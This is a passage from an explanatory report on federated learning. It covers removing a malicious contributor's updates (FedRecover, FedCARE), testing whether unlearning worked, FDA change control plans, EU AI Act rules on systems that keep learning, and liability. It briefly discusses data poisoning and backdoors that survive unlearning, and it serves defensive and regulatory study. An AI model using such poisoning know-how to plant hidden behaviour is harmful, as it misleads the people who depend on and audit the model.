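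Subtracting the contributor's past updates can leave the model far from where retraining without that contributor would have put it. In the earlier example, A's loss is lowest at $w=0$ and B's at $w=10$. With one step per round, 20 rounds starting from 0 bring the shared model to about 7.98, with B's updates adding 14.38 and A's taking away 6.40. Subtracting B's total leaves the model at −6.40, while retraining with A alone would have left it at 0. The results differ because A's updates were computed from a model that B's updates had already moved.

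*FedRecover* (2022) proposes a way to account for those reactions. The server saves the shared model and every contributor's update from each round. After it identifies the malicious contributors, it goes back to the starting model and replays the training without them. For each remaining contributor, it estimates the gradient at the new point $\hat w$ from the saved gradient $g$ at the old point $w$:

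$$\hat g=g+H(\hat w-w).$$

Here $H$ is an estimate of the curvature, or how the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the example, A's saved gradient at any point is $w$ and its curvature is 1. At $\hat w=0$, the formula gives $w+(0-w)=0$, so the replayed model correctly stays at 0.

A neural network's curvature changes as its parameters change, and the server has to estimate that curvature from the saved history. The remaining contributors therefore calculate some exact updates to limit errors in the estimates, but this is still much less work for them than full retraining. The saved history can require a lot of storage. With 100 contributors per round, 1,000 rounds and ten million parameters at four bytes each, the saved updates take up four terabytes.

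FedRecover also relies on the server correctly identifying the malicious contributors. If it misses one, the replay includes that attacker's updates again. The paper leaves for future work attackers who plan for the whole sequence of training, detection and recovery.

### How well does unlearning work?

Other methods change the finished model directly. Some train it to do worse on the departing contributor's data, then repair the damage with the other contributors' data. *FedCARE* (2026) reports results close to retraining on a standard set of small photographs. After it removed one contributor, the model was 78.52% accurate on that contributor's images, compared with 78.63% after retraining. Accuracy stayed high because the other contributors had similar images, so a good unlearning method shouldn't make the model fail on the removed data. In a separate test that removed individual images,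 an attacker trying to tell whether an image had been in the training data did little better than chance.

Matching accuracy is necessary but doesn't prove that the withdrawn update's influence is gone, since a backdoor can survive without affecting accuracy. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning* trained a model with ten contributors, then retrained it several times with nine. It concluded that the distance between the models' parameters is not an effective test either, partly because retraining is itself random.

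*Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) makes a fuller comparison, in which one of 64 contributors sends wrong labels. It compares each unlearned model with a retrained one on accuracy and on how much the model reveals about its training data. It also counts the resources used in the original training, because some methods use more in every round so that removal will take less later. The experiment assumes the bad contributor has already been identified, but identifying it may be the hardest part in practice.

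Contributors may also want proof that the coordinator has carried out a withdrawal they requested. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes a quick check and compares it with a zero-knowledge proof of the training. On three datasets, verifying the zero-knowledge proof took between half an hour and nearly seven hours.

Privacy protection makes all of this harder. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a server without the original data must rely on indirect signals, such as saved updates, and may only partly remove the data's influence. With secure aggregation, the server doesn't have the individual updates, so it can't run FedRecover. In Google's 2026 system, once the decryption keys have expired, nobody can retrain a model to exclude a particular phone's typing.

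Systems that pool updates have to limit each contributor's influence before combining the updates because they can't reliably remove it afterward. Differential privacy limits a single phone's influence well, but it is much less effective against a large group of attackers. After a group attack, restoring an earlier version of the model may be the only practical remedy.

### Approval in advance: the FDA's change plans

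Regulators have usually approved a product in one fixed form. In the United States, a company that significantly changes an approved medical device normally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. For the kidney model, every retraining could require a new submission.

In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. In its final guidance for devices that use AI, published in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

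The company must say whether each change will be automatic, made by software alone, or manual, requiring a person to act, review or decide. It must also say whether the change will be global, reaching all devices in the same form, or local, adapting a device to one hospital or patient.

If the 50 hospitals all receive a retrained kidney model after a committee has reviewed it, the change is global and manual. The plan could name the type of patient data, the training method, the test set and the lowest acceptable accuracy for each important group. If a candidate model fell below any of these minimums, the company couldn't release it under the plan.

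If each hospital's copy instead adjusted itself every night, the changes would be local and automatic, and the protocol would have to work separately at each hospital. A hospital with 100 patients a day needs about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one patient in 1,000, so its copy would change many more times before the hospital could test the first change. A company could limit how far each copy may move from the approved model, but it would still have to show that every model within that limit is acceptable.

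With such a plan, the FDA approves a method and its limits before the resulting models exist. This protects against faults only if the plan's tests would catch them. A plan that measured only average accuracy would have let through several of the failures described in earlier sections.

### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In these loops, a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. The article also requires suitable measures against poisoning of data and models.

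Article 43 covers approval. A high-risk system must go through a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, a change to the system or its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents for the first assessment.

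This resembles the FDA's approach, but the Act doesn't require the provider to classify updates as automatic or manual, or as global or local. A provider can decide in advance how it will retrain a model and how accurate the result must be, but it can't predict everything the model will learn. If a model slowly became worse for one group in a way the provider's documents didn't cover, that could be a substantial modification, but the Act leaves open how anyone would notice it.

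These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### What the rules leave open

Most of the pooled systems described so far are neither medical devices nor obviously high-risk under the Act. A keyboard or a coding assistant can change every day without anyone outside the company approving the change.

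*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) examines how AI law would be affected if models keep changing. Some laws, including parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53, decide which models to regulate partly by how much computing power was used to train them. That measure will be less informative if models gain abilities in use. An audit before release also becomes less useful if the model later learns something dangerous from a laboratory's everyday work.

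He then asks who should be liable. In his example, a developer makes sure that its model doesn't discriminate by race, a second company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to detect it, while the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls the model. Regulators could monitor each copy continuously, but that would raise privacy concerns.

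Wilf-Townsend describes his argument as speculative. He wrote in December 2025, when no company had released a general-purpose model that learned continually from use. His argument applies most strongly when each user's copy changes separately. When a coordinator tests and releases one shared model, it keeps both expertise and control, and is a natural target for regulation.

When a pooled update causes harm, it can be unclear whether the coordinator or the contributors are liable. Suppose wrong labels at one hospital cause the shared model to miss a kidney injury at another. The first hospital supplied the labels, the coordinator released the update, and the second hospital chose to rely on the model. If secure aggregation hid the individual contributions, the coordinator may be unable to show whose data caused the error.
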